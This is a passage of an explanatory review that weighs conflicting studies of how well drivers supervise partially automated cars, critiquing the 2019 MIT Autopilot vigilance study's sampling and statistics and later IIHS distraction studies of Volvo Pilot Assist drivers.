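# Weighing Conflicting Studies of How Well People Supervise Partially Autonomous Systems

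## What the dispute is about

Many new cars can stay in their lane and keep their distance from the car ahead for miles at a time, as long as a driver watches the road and is ready to take over. Engineers call this partial automation, and Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Researchers disagree about how well drivers watch the road. In 2019 Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* that the Tesla drivers they had recorded stayed vigilant while using the system. Later studies, some from the same MIT research programme, found that drivers using partial automation looked away from the road more and took their hands off the wheel more.

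Whether the two findings actually contradict each other depends on what each team measured, because a driver can look away often and still catch every hazard, or keep watching the road and miss one.

### What the driver has to do

The usual scale of automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineers' association. The scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). At level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At level 2, called partial automation, it does both at once, but the driver must still watch the road throughout. At level 3 the system also takes over watching the road, within set conditions. The level depends on which feature is in use, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 on the exit ramp. Cars at every level may have automatic emergency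 braking, which does not count towards the level because it acts only for an instant.

In a chart for the public, carried in SAE Update (2022), SAE tells drivers that they are driving whenever these features are on, even with their feet off the pedals. Regulators take the same position. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems, came into force in September 2024. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, which contributed to the rules, says that under them the driver is fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

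SAE defines its levels by the duty the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver does. A driver who stops watching the road still has that duty but is neglecting it. Researchers therefore can't tell from the label "level 2" whether anyone is watching, and have to observe drivers to find out.

The division of labour is also less clear in a real car than on the chart. Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues pointed out in *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation* that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, stayed on only if drivers kept their hands on the wheel and steered a little themselves. That made it arguable whether the car was steering or helping the driver to steer. Drivers also had to know when the system was fit to use, which depended on speed, lane markings, curves, weather and other conditions, and changed with software updates. Of 13 Tesla owners who answered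 the team's questionnaire, six had learned about Autopilot from the owner's manual. Seven said they often used it in rain or snow, conditions the manual lists as harming its performance. Thirteen people are too few to estimate how common this is, but supervision clearly includes deciding when to switch the system on.

### How cars check on the driver

Carmakers know that drivers' attention drifts, and most cars with partial automation have a way to detect it. Three kinds of sensor are common. A torque sensor measures turning force on the steering wheel, a touch sensor detects contact with it, and a driver-facing camera tracks the eyes or head. When the readings suggest that the driver is not paying attention, the car gives an attention reminder, which escalates if the driver does not respond.

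Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded how this worked in the 2020 Tesla Model 3, which relied on steering-wheel torque. At first, the central screen flashed a blue light and displayed a written request to turn the wheel slightly, without any sound. If the driver did not respond within about 15 seconds, the light flashed faster and a tone sounded, then two tones. At the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed, and Autopilot locked the driver out for the rest of the trip. The sequence sometimes skipped stages.

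All these sensors measure a stand-in for attention. A torque sensor cannot register a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it. Among episodes with only a first-stage reminder where the video showed the hands clearly enough, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52 percent. The sensor also responds to force from any source, and drivers silenced about 3 percent of the reminders with a knee or another body part. Cameras come closer to measuring attention, but they can also fail. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that a BMW system did not react when testers covered the camera lens or the driver's face. No sensor on the market can detect when a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else.

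The timing of reminders varies too. The testers were from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, whose staff also worked on the Model 3 study. IIHS wants a warning in two forms, such as sound and light, within 10 seconds, and a third form or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. In its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, one Nissan system gave a two-form warning after about six seconds and pulsed the brakes at around 21. Seven other systems had given no two-form warning by 15 seconds. A driver who looked down for 12 seconds would get a two-form warning in some cars but not others, so counting reminders is a poor way to compare drivers across brands.

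### Vigilance, and two things that resemble it

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical events. It gives the example of a long, straight highway with little traffic.

Research on how well people keep watch began during the Second World War. As their watch went on, British airborne radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German U-boats, though they were well trained and had every reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a clock with a single pointer and no numbers. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the pointer moved one step a second, but 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, it moved a double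 step, which the observer had to report.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many tasks. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break restored performance, as did a telephone call in the middle of the watch. The caller told observers to try harder, but Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute the benefit to the interruption, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

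Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the standard tool here, separates two possibilities. One is a fall in sensitivity (d′), which is the distance between the average impressions made by a signal and a non-signal, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. The other is a stricter criterion, meaning that the observer notices as much as before but wants to be surer before reporting it. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that the observer has stopped attending by looking away, dozing off or daydreaming. The distinction matters for cars because a camera can detect only some of these lapses in attention, and it can't detect a fall in sensitivity or a stricter criterion.

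Mackworth's 10 percent can't be carried over to driving. Dangerous failures of a car's automation occur much less often than 36 times an hour, and experiments collected in the National Academies chapter show that people detect fewer signals when signals are rarer. But a stopped lorry is much easier to see than a double step of a pointer, and the same chapter reports that people detect stronger and longer-lasting signals better. Drivers can also take back control when they get bored, which Mackworth's observers could not do. The laboratory work gives good reason to expect some decline in a car but very little idea of how large it would be.

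Complacency, by contrast, means relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and it grows out of good experience with the system. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, heard from pilots that they had trouble following along with the automation, and he commented that watching a system do well is very tiring. NASA researchers studying highly automated cockpits found that the more dependable the automation was, the harder people found it to monitor. In practice, then, the decrement and complacency reinforce each other. But a complacent driver can be inattentive in the first minute of a trip, even when well-rested, because the previous hundred trips went fine. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*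 that the Tesla driver in a serious accident was almost always an experienced user, and that the trouble was "more one of complacency".

Behavioural adaptation to reminders means learning how much inattention the system allows. Mueller and colleagues followed drivers new to Autopilot for a month. As the weeks passed, the drivers triggered more first-stage reminders but fewer of the later, harsher ones. They had apparently learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated. Drivers can adapt this way without being tired or overestimating what the car can do.

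These three look much alike on video, since each can show up as eyes off the road. Timing helps to identify the decrement, which builds within a drive and eases after a break. Complacency and adaptation both build over weeks or months. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change something, such as the delay before the first reminder, and see whether drivers' habits changed with it. The remedies also differ, since a rest stop does little for someone who trusts the car too much.

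### Four questions that people run together

When someone asks whether drivers stay vigilant with partial automation, they may be asking any of these:

1. Do drivers look away from the road more?
2. Do they miss hazards, or respond to them too late?
3. Does either problem get worse, and if so over the minutes of a drive or over months of ownership?
4. Do more crashes follow?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. A driver can spend more time looking away from the road without missing more hazards. For example, a commuter might have a 40-minute drive, most of it on an empty, straight road that ends in a busy interchange. Driving by hand, she looks away for four minutes in total. With partial automation on, she looks away for eight, and all the extra time is on the empty stretch. The day's three hazards (a merging lorry, a sudden queue and a closed lane) all come at the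 interchange, where she watches as closely as she does when driving by hand, and she responds to each in good time.

The MIT team had something like this in mind in 2019 when it used the term "functional vigilance". As The Drive quotes the definition, the term covers both detecting critical signals and being able to choose when to drive and when to supervise. The commuter does well on both, but her record depends on hazards turning up where she expects them. If a van broke down on the empty stretch one morning in the second year, the extra four minutes could matter a great deal, and a few months of recording would probably not include that morning. The example shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that looking away is harmless. Researchers who study glances have reason to worry about it, since Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer spells of looking away were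 linked to a higher crash risk.

The third question requires the most attention to timescale. Researchers who compare the start and end of single trips can find the vigilance decrement but will miss anything that takes a month to develop. If they follow new owners for a month, they can see the owners learn the reminders but cannot tell whether the owners' behaviour has settled by then.

Crashes are even less directly related to how well drivers supervise. A missed hazard leads to a crash only if both the automation and the emergency braking fail to deal with it. Partial automation might also prevent some crashes that people cause when they steer and brake for themselves, so drivers could miss more hazards without crashing more often. So far this is only a possibility, and IIHS, which calls partial automation a convenience feature, sees no evidence that it makes driving safer.

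### Two meanings of "disengagement"

This literature is easy to misread because "disengagement" has two meanings. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, it means that the automation turns off and the driver has control. Mueller and colleagues use it for a driver's distraction, drowsiness or inattention. Rule-makers also use the second sense. The April 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), calls for better "driver disengagement monitoring". A large number of disengagements can therefore mean that alert drivers step in often or that drivers have stopped paying attention. "Takeover" is a safer word for the first sense, and "driver inattention" for the second, whether the driver's eyes, hands or mind are off the driving task.

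## The 2019 MIT study that found drivers stayed vigilant

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* came out of a much larger project, the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology programme, a naturalistic study in which researchers fit cameras to cars and record ordinary driving without setting tasks or staging events. In *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2017) describe a fleet of 29 cars, including 23 Tesla Model S or Model X cars, and report 122 drivers and 511,638 miles.

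### How the programme recorded drivers

A small computer in the boot switched on whenever the car did. It saved video of the driver's face, the cabin and the road ahead, normally at 30 frames a second, along with the car's location and data from its internal network. The researchers therefore had recordings of whole trips, including the long stretches when nothing happened.

Some people in the programme borrowed a car from MIT for a month. Others drove their own cars, which the team fitted with cameras for over a year. The team found volunteers through flyers, social networks, online forums, referrals and word of mouth, and paid owners for the time they spent on installation, maintenance visits and questionnaires. Participants could ask the team to delete particular trips, dates or times. A driver could have used this to remove an embarrassing lapse, though there is no sign that anyone did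 so.

A consortium of organisations with an interest in vehicle technology funded the study. Fridman and colleagues present it as a case of competitors collaborating, and they name carmakers, parts suppliers and insurers among those who would want the data. Full members may use the recordings for their own commercial purposes. The paper includes a disclaimer that the conclusions are the authors' own and that members have not approved them. The work therefore depends on firms with a stake in the answer, but it is hard to tell which answer they would prefer. A rival carmaker might welcome favourable findings about partial automation in general but had no obvious reason to want them about Tesla.

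### What the team counted

The Autopilot analysis covered 323,384 miles, according to Rei's *MIT Study*, a reader's summary on the technology site Slashdot. Drivers had Autopilot on for 34.8 percent of those miles, or about 112,500. Business Insider reported 21 cars. The number of drivers is less certain because couples shared some cars. A year earlier, della Cava (2018), in *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, reported 34 owners in 22 cars.

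The team then collected 18,928 takeovers. Annotators watched each one and decided whether it involved a challenging scenario, which the team called a "tricky situation". If it did, they judged whether the driver had anticipated it or responded in time. Several people reviewed each tricky situation until they agreed. According to Business Insider, a response counted as late if the driver took more than one second to react.

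Reports differ on how many tricky situations there were. The figure in the abstract of *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* is 8,729, and Rei's is 8,682. The abstract is the better authority, and the gap of 47 is too small to affect anything below. Only Rei gives the breakdown by type of response, so the counts here use the lower total:

| Driver's response | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
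| Slow response or missed detection | 0% | 0 |
| Rapid or timely response | 4.5% | 390 |
| Anticipatory reaction | 90.6% | 7,870 |
| Other | 4.9% | 425 |

An anticipatory reaction stops the situation from arising, as when a driver sees roadworks in the distance and switches Autopilot off before reaching them. That is good driving, but such a takeover can't be late, because the trouble hasn't started yet. Only about 390 episodes show someone reacting in good time to trouble that had already started. Rei does not explain what went into "other". The abstract still describes drivers as functionally vigilant in every case, so the team must have seen no lapses in vigilance in those 425 episodes.

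By the study's totals, drivers using this version of Autopilot took over about once every six miles and met a tricky situation about once every 13, which at 60 miles an hour is every 13 minutes. In a comment under Rei's summary, someone who said he was a participant wrote that he had learned the system coped badly just after the crest of a hill, and that he watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits. Much of what the annotators called tricky was probably similar, with drivers meeting a weakness they knew about in a place they knew.

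The authors thought drivers stayed vigilant because they had learned the system's limits by using it and ran into trouble often enough not to trust it too much. Business Insider reports that drivers also used Autopilot in places it was not designed for, which the authors thought had made them more attentive. If they are right, drivers could supervise a more reliable system less carefully, as NASA's work on dependable cockpits would also suggest. The cars in the study were old even in 2019. Fewer than a quarter had Tesla's second generation of Autopilot hardware, and most of the miles were driven on early software, so at best the finding describes people supervising a system that needed help every few miles.

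The authors acknowledged much of this. They cautioned against extending the result to all Autopilot users or to other carmakers' systems. They noted the small sample, the subjective judgements, the tech-savvy owners and the absence of high-risk groups such as teenage drivers, and they accepted that problems might appear over periods longer than they had studied. They also disclosed, according to Business Insider, that they had not recorded hazards that did not lead to a takeover. This omission weakens the result far more than the other limitations do.

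### Why a missed hazard left no record

An episode entered the analysis because a takeover had occurred. Consider a car on Autopilot that comes up behind a vehicle stopped partly in its lane. Any of these might follow:

1. The driver sees the vehicle in good time and takes over. The episode enters the sample as a timely response.
2. The driver sees it, judges that Autopilot is coping, and leaves the system on. There is no takeover and so no record.
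3. The driver never sees it, and Autopilot steers or brakes successfully. Again there is no record.
4. The driver never sees it until the car is in trouble, and then grabs the wheel. The episode enters the sample as a late response.
5. The driver never sees it and the car crashes. The dataset contained no crashes.

The third outcome is a failure of vigilance that the analysis could not detect. Unless there was a crash, a missed hazard could count against drivers only if Autopilot also failed and the driver then noticed the problem.

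The effect could be large. Suppose drivers meet 10,000 hazards, notice 9,000 of them and take over each time. They miss the other 1,000. The car handles 999 of those, and the driver takes over late in the remaining one. An analyst who looks only at takeovers finds one late response in 9,001, a failure rate of about 0.01 percent, even though drivers missed 10 percent of the hazards. If the car had handled the last hazard too, the analyst would have found no late responses.

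Takeovers started by the car could have provided some independent evidence, but della Cava reported that they made up only 0.5 percent of the nearly 20,000 counted by 2018. Events therefore entered the sample almost entirely because the driver had done something. Della Cava took the low figure as a hint that these owners were not abusing the system, since abuse would set off warnings to take back control. But a driver who answers an attention reminder by nudging the wheel keeps Autopilot on, so no takeover is counted, and drivers could have received many reminders despite the low figure.

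The cameras recorded every trip in full, so the equipment did not force any of this on the team. In their 2017 paper, Fridman and colleagues had criticised earlier naturalistic studies for examining only short episodes around crashes and near-crashes and leaving most of the driving unanalysed. They wanted to follow drivers' glances over hundreds of hours of automated driving, using computer vision because people could never label billions of video frames by hand. For the vigilance paper, the team went back to short episodes and human annotators. They may have had practical reasons, but the choice excluded the recordings most likely to show a missed hazard, those in which the driver did nothing.

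The takeovers are still informative. The owners used Autopilot for a third of their driving but stepped in every few miles, which people don't do when they have handed over the job and stopped thinking about it. They mostly stepped in early. If drivers had often been startled into grabbing the wheel at the last second, the sample would have included some of those takeovers. The annotators found none in 8,729 tricky situations, which is decent evidence that these drivers, in these cars, seldom rescued themselves at the last moment.

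### Whether the definition of functional vigilance helps

A defender of the paper could answer that the objection assumes the wrong definition of vigilance. Mackworth's clock test measured whether people detected every signal, but the paper studies functional vigilance, which also covers choosing when to supervise. By that definition, a driver who takes over before a difficult junction and relaxes on an empty road is doing the job properly. Takeovers are direct evidence of that skill, so it seems fair to use them to study it.

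The reply has some merit. In the 90.6 percent of responses that were anticipatory, drivers chose to take control ahead of trouble. Glances alone would make the commuter who looks away only on the empty stretch seem like a worse supervisor than she is, and the authors were right to want a concept that credits her for choosing when to look away.

But self-regulation can also fail, and those failures are missing from the sample too. A driver who regulates badly leaves Autopilot on when the road calls for a human, and if the car gets through anyway, there is no takeover to annotate. Measuring the other half of the definition, the ability to detect critical signals, requires counting all the signals, including those the driver missed. Redefining vigilance doesn't add the missing failures to the data. The team established that when drivers took over in a tricky situation, they did so in time, but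 this doesn't show that they were vigilant whenever Autopilot was on.

The definition is also hard to reconcile with one of the authors' explanations. If functional vigilance includes choosing well where to use the system, then switching it on where it was not designed to work looks like a lapse. Yet the authors treated such use as helping drivers stay alert by teaching them the system's limits. Both could be true of the same driver, who learns from experiments that would have been safer to avoid. Still, it is odd for bad self-regulation to improve results on a measure of good self-regulation, and the annotators' judgments of individual takeovers could not separate the two.

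### How much a count of zero can rule out

A commenter on Slashdot objected that no one should believe a result of zero without a confidence interval, and that known incidents already contradicted it. In Utah, for instance, a Tesla driver had been looking at her phone before the car hit a stopped fire engine at 60 miles an hour. The authors had made no claim about drivers outside their dataset, but the commenter was right that zero events in a sample does not mean the true rate is zero. The confidence interval is easy to calculate.

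Suppose every tricky situation carries the same chance *p* of a late response, and that the situations are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no late response in *n* situations is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest value of *p* that the data leave open is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

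For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 8,729 tricky situations, the upper limit is 0.034 percent, or about one late response in 2,900.

The result is weaker than it looks because the situations were not independent. They came from 21 cars, with more than 400 per car. A careful driver is careful the first time and the four-hundredth, so later episodes from the same driver add much less information than the early ones, a problem called clustering.

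We can instead treat each driver as the unit and ask what share of drivers might respond late often enough that months of recording would have caught it. If there were 20 drivers and none showed the problem, the upper limit on that share is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. Counting all 34 owners from the year before would lower it to about 8 percent. So the same data that seem to rule out a rate above one late response in 2,900 situations can't rule out that one driver in seven is prone to late responses. Even this assumes that the volunteers were a random draw from Autopilot users, which they were not.

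The crash data are even weaker evidence. By the rule of three, zero crashes in about 112,500 Autopilot miles is compatible with a rate as high as one per 37,500 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 12,500 miles a year on Autopilot would crash every three years on average. Nobody thinks Autopilot is that dangerous, but counting crashes in a dataset this small can't distinguish a safe system from a terrible one.

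All these limits apply to failures that could have entered the sample. To say anything about missed hazards in general, one more quantity is needed. Let *m* be the share of hazards that drivers miss, and let *r* be the share of missed hazards that end in a late takeover anyway, because the automation fails and the driver has to grab the wheel. If drivers take over for every hazard they do notice, late responses will make up this fraction of the sample:

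*mr* / (1 − *m* + *mr*)

Setting the fraction equal to the upper limit of 0.034 percent, and generously treating the situations as independent, shows how many hazards drivers could be missing:

| Missed hazards that end in a late takeover (*r*) | Highest share of hazards missed (*m*) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |

If Autopilot rescued the driver 999 times in 1,000, the annotators might not have seen a single late response even if drivers missed a quarter of all hazards. We can't estimate *r* from takeovers alone, and it must vary a great deal between hazards. When Autopilot handles something badly, like the crest of a hill, an inattentive driver soon has to grab the wheel, so *r* is high and the absence of late responses is strong evidence of vigilance. For hazards that Autopilot almost always handles well, *r* is tiny and the same result is very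 weak evidence. Unfortunately, safety researchers worry most about this second kind of hazard, which the car handles correctly on hundreds of trips and then one day doesn't.

The zero also depends on the annotators' judgment. To tell whether a driver had reacted within a second, they had to decide when the situation began, which is open to interpretation even with video at 30 frames a second. They also knew the driver had taken over, since that was why they were watching the clip. They discussed each case until everyone agreed, which hides how often they disagreed at first. If two annotators had initially differed on even 1 percent of the tricky situations, 87 cases would be in doubt, while the upper limit allows for three.

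### Who took part, and who used the result

The best-known critique came from Edward Niedermeyer, a senior editor at The Drive, who thought the study had recruited the wrong drivers. The team had found participants on forums such as Tesla Motors Club, where many members admire the company and some own its shares. Niedermeyer argued that such people would probably make a show of driving safely for a study that might vindicate a product they loved. He also complained that the programme screened participants' criminal and driving records and gave them more thorough training than an ordinary buyer would get.

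The complaint about screening and training doesn't seem to apply to the Tesla drivers in della Cava's report, who owned the cars they drove. Fridman and colleagues describe those steps for people who borrowed MIT's cars for a month, and the training covered the Volvo and Cadillac systems by name but not Autopilot.

The complaint about enthusiasts is harder to dismiss. The participant who commented on Slashdot had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre, which is far from random sampling. When other readers asked whether being filmed had made him more careful, he said he remembered the cameras and paid extra attention perhaps 1 percent of the time, and otherwise ignored them. People could plausibly forget a camera after a year, which is one advantage of long recordings. But he is one volunteer describing his own behaviour, and the people most bothered by cameras would not have signed up.

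Self-selection probably made the drivers look better than average, though nobody can say by how much. Studying only takeovers is a bigger problem because it leaves most missed hazards out of the data. This would be true even if the team had drawn its drivers at random from every Tesla owner in the country.

Critics also questioned Fridman's motives. Early in the programme, the electric-car news site Electrek reported that he had presented it at a Tesla owners' event as a way to prove that driver assistance made driving safer. If Electrek's word "prove" reflects what he said, he had a view about the answer before the data were in. Niedermeyer saw further evidence of bias in the programme's stated aim of understanding how human-AI interaction in driving "can be safe and enjoyable". That seems weak evidence, since most engineers hope to make things safe and pleasant to use.

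Niedermeyer had reasons to be unfriendly to Fridman, and to his credit he listed several. Fridman had blocked him on Twitter after he criticised an earlier project, and Niedermeyer wrote that this and other signs of a pro-Tesla leaning had "undoubtedly affected my perspective". He also acknowledged that his article gave Fridman no space to respond, and he offered to publish a reply. According to the note about him at the end, his book on Tesla was due out that year, so he too had something to gain from the controversy. None of this affects whether the sampling objection is correct. Anyone can check it against the paper's description of its method, and the authors conceded the main fact.

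The programme's methods paper passed peer review and appeared in the journal IEEE Access. The team posted the vigilance paper on an MIT website without peer review, and the press picked it up from there. Anima Anandkumar, then director of research at the chipmaker Nvidia, suggested that Fridman seek peer review, and by Niedermeyer's account Fridman also blocked her. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the American road safety regulator, later called the study "deeply flawed". Review would not have changed the recordings, and plenty of reviewed papers have worse problems, but a competent reviewer would very likely have asked for confidence intervals, the rate at which annotators first disagreed, and some account of the hazards that drivers did not respond to.

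People repeated the result without its qualifications. MIT's own web summary, copied into the forum thread *MIT study shows humans remain vigilant on autopilot*, was fairly careful. It limited its claim to drivers "in this dataset" and said they "appear to maintain a relatively high degree of functional vigilance". Rei, however, called the results conclusive. Elon Musk cited the study on Twitter to defend Autopilot, as he and Tesla have done with other statistics. Niedermeyer complained that Musk had quoted it very selectively and left out the caveats. Niedermeyer did not hold the MIT team responsible for this, though he thought they should have anticipated it.

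Tesla then offered Fridman an interview with Musk for his podcast. In *Elon Musk*, Fridman (2019) told listeners that the offer came after the paper's release and that he had accepted with full control over the questions and what to publish. If that timing is right, the interview can't have influenced the analysis. But it brought Fridman a much larger audience, so from then on he was not a disinterested judge of the paper's merits.

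### What became of the paper

The paper later disappeared from MIT's website. It is unclear who removed it, and neither MIT nor Fridman seems to have given a public reason. There is no known retraction or correction, so the removal is poor evidence that anyone at MIT had judged the findings wrong. No journal appears to have published the paper. As of November 2026, Fridman's own list of publications included the programme's methods paper and more than a dozen older and more obscure items, but not the vigilance study.

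Fridman left the MIT AgeLab, the group behind the programme, in 2019, and writes on his project web page that he is no longer actively involved. Bryan Reimer and others who had helped to build the programme continued the work. In *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) again studied the moment when drivers take over from Autopilot. Within a few years, Electrek reported that researchers using the programme's recordings had found that drivers' attention fell noticeably when Autopilot was on.

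## Naturalistic studies that found attention fell

After 2019, researchers went back to recordings of ordinary driving to study where drivers' eyes and hands were, instead of how well they took over. Most found that drivers looked away from the road more, or let go of the wheel more, with partial automation on. The samples were small, though. Much of the work also came from the same MIT programme that had produced the 2019 paper, so the studies are less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number.

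### Where Tesla owners looked

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), Morando and colleagues studied takeovers, as the 2019 team had, but coded the driver's glances before and after each one instead of grading the response. They built a statistical model from 290 non-urgent takeovers, all started by the driver on highways. Drivers looked at the road less before they took over than afterwards. With Autopilot on, they made fewer of the off-road glances that driving requires, such as mirror checks. They mostly looked down or at the centre screen instead, and 22 percent of those glances lasted more than two seconds. The news site ScienceAlert gave the figure without Autopilot as 4 percent. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between.

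However, drivers take over for a reason. If an exit or heavy traffic is coming up, they will watch the road more closely afterwards whether or not Autopilot was on before, so the traffic situation probably explains some of the difference.

A related paper on 16 Tesla owners, *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), also covered the moment drivers switched Autopilot on and the steady use that followed, all in free-flowing highway traffic. Glances down and to the centre screen rose above 18 percent immediately after drivers switched it on, and hands-free driving increased by 32 percent. Both stayed high until drivers were about to take over again.

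A vigilance decrement builds up over a drive, but these owners turned their attention elsewhere as soon as the car began steering, which suggests a different cause. They may have trusted the car too much, learned what the reminders allow, or sensibly judged that the next few miles were easy, but we can't tell which from glances alone.

### Owners, beginners and borrowed cars

In 2019, researchers at Virginia Tech compared two groups of drivers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. One group owned cars with partial automation and knew the systems well. The other was new to the technology and drove borrowed cars. The owners were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off, while the beginners were more distracted with the systems off. The beginners' recordings seem to have come from the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a project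 for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that lent ten cars to 120 people for four weeks each.

The Virginia Tech team proposed that drivers are wary while they learn what a system can do, then relax and turn their attention to other things. That is plausible, but the team did not follow any driver through both stages. People who buy these cars may instead be more inclined to multitask, or may drive on easier roads.

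Following the same people over time is a better test. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed volunteers who borrowed cars in Massachusetts. Ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, and ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but doesn't steer. The researchers checked whether drivers were handling electronics or had taken both hands off the wheel.

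IIHS, which ran the study with MIT, first announced that the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show such signs after a month of using Pilot Assist as at the beginning. The team then found errors in its coding of the Volvo video, recoded all of that footage, and dropped the Range Rover drivers, whose data had not gone through the same checks. In a note added to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS raised the figure to more than three times and said drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as at the start. IIHS deserves credit for correcting the record publicly, but the follow-up study shows a problem with the 17-fold figure.

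### Three groups of Volvo drivers

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, analysed the recoded footage of the original ten drivers (group A) alongside two new groups, B and C. They measured how much of the time drivers spent on tasks that need the eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. They counted only highway driving at more than 25 miles an hour. The 2024 preprint, *Rinse and repeat*, gives these percentages:

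| Group | Weeks 1–2, by hand | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, by hand | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist (weeks 1–2, then 3–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6, 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4, 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0, 7.9 |

Groups A and B were careful with Pilot Assist for two weeks and then became more than three times as distracted, much as the Virginia Tech team would have predicted. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and hardly changed.

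Some of these figures are based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group A used Pilot Assist for a combined hour. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of it, which is a little under four minutes, or about 20 episodes at the average length of 11 seconds. The 17-fold increase that IIHS announced comes from those four minutes. In the preprint, 17 is the ratio of the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist to the odds when driving by hand, with a 95 percent interval from 3 to 88. Compared with the first fortnight, the ratio is between nine and ten. IIHS's original announcement had also made the comparison with manual driving, so its correction seems to have attached the figure of 17 to the wrong comparison.

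IIHS also overstated the new results. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reported that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of the second fortnight, but over the whole month, with each fortnight weighted by its hours, only group C was more distracted with Pilot Assist. Group A was distracted for about 10.7 percent of its driving time with Pilot Assist and 14.3 percent without it, and group B for 10.9 and 11.6 percent.

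Several things had changed at once for group C, and any of them could have made its drivers more relaxed. Volvo had updated the software twice, so the steering stayed on more continuously and the hands-on-wheel warnings were more insistent. The researchers had started recruiting people who did more highway driving. They had also changed the training. Groups A and B heard mostly about where the system works and what it can't do, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Ian Reagan, who led the study, told IIHS that the team couldn't be sure the software was responsible for the differences between groups.

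Chance could also explain this result. Percentages pooled over hours of driving give the most weight to whoever drives most. Suppose eight of group C's nine drivers had each used Pilot Assist for an hour in the first fortnight and been distracted 10 percent of the time, while the ninth had used it for ten hours and been distracted half the time. The group would have logged 18 hours and been distracted for 32 percent of them, almost exactly the published figures, even though eight of the nine drivers had behaved like groups A and B. This example is hypothetical, but on another measure, one driver in group C, who liked to steer with a leg, did account for 87 percent of the group's hands-free time with adaptive cruise control in the second fortnight.

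The kind of distraction also varied. With Pilot Assist on, group A took to handling phones and letting go of the wheel. Group B ate and groomed, and in the second fortnight never handled a phone or let go of the wheel. Group C mostly used phones and the car's own controls. The preprint reports 91 odds ratios across groups, behaviours and comparisons, so even if Pilot Assist had no effect on anyone, four or five ratios should pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Picking out the most alarming behaviour in each group will therefore partly select for noise.

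The direction of the difference in the second fortnight did replicate, with all three groups more distracted when using Pilot Assist than when driving by hand. For all the visual and manual tasks combined, though, only group B's difference was statistically significant. A sample of ten drivers can suggest that an effect exists and in which direction, but it can't establish how large the effect is or how quickly it develops, both of which the results from the first ten drivers had seemed to show.

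Reagan and colleagues called group C's behaviour unexpected and said it made an even stronger case for monitoring drivers. If distraction supports that recommendation whether it grows or was there all along, the recommendation depends little on the time course. It could still be right, since a driver who is distracted a third of the time is a worry either way. But these data no longer support the specific claim that drivers need a couple of weeks to become complacent.

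### Whether the road explains the difference

All of these comparisons share a weakness. Drivers decide when to switch partial automation on, and they tend to do it on easy roads, where they might eat or text even when driving by hand.

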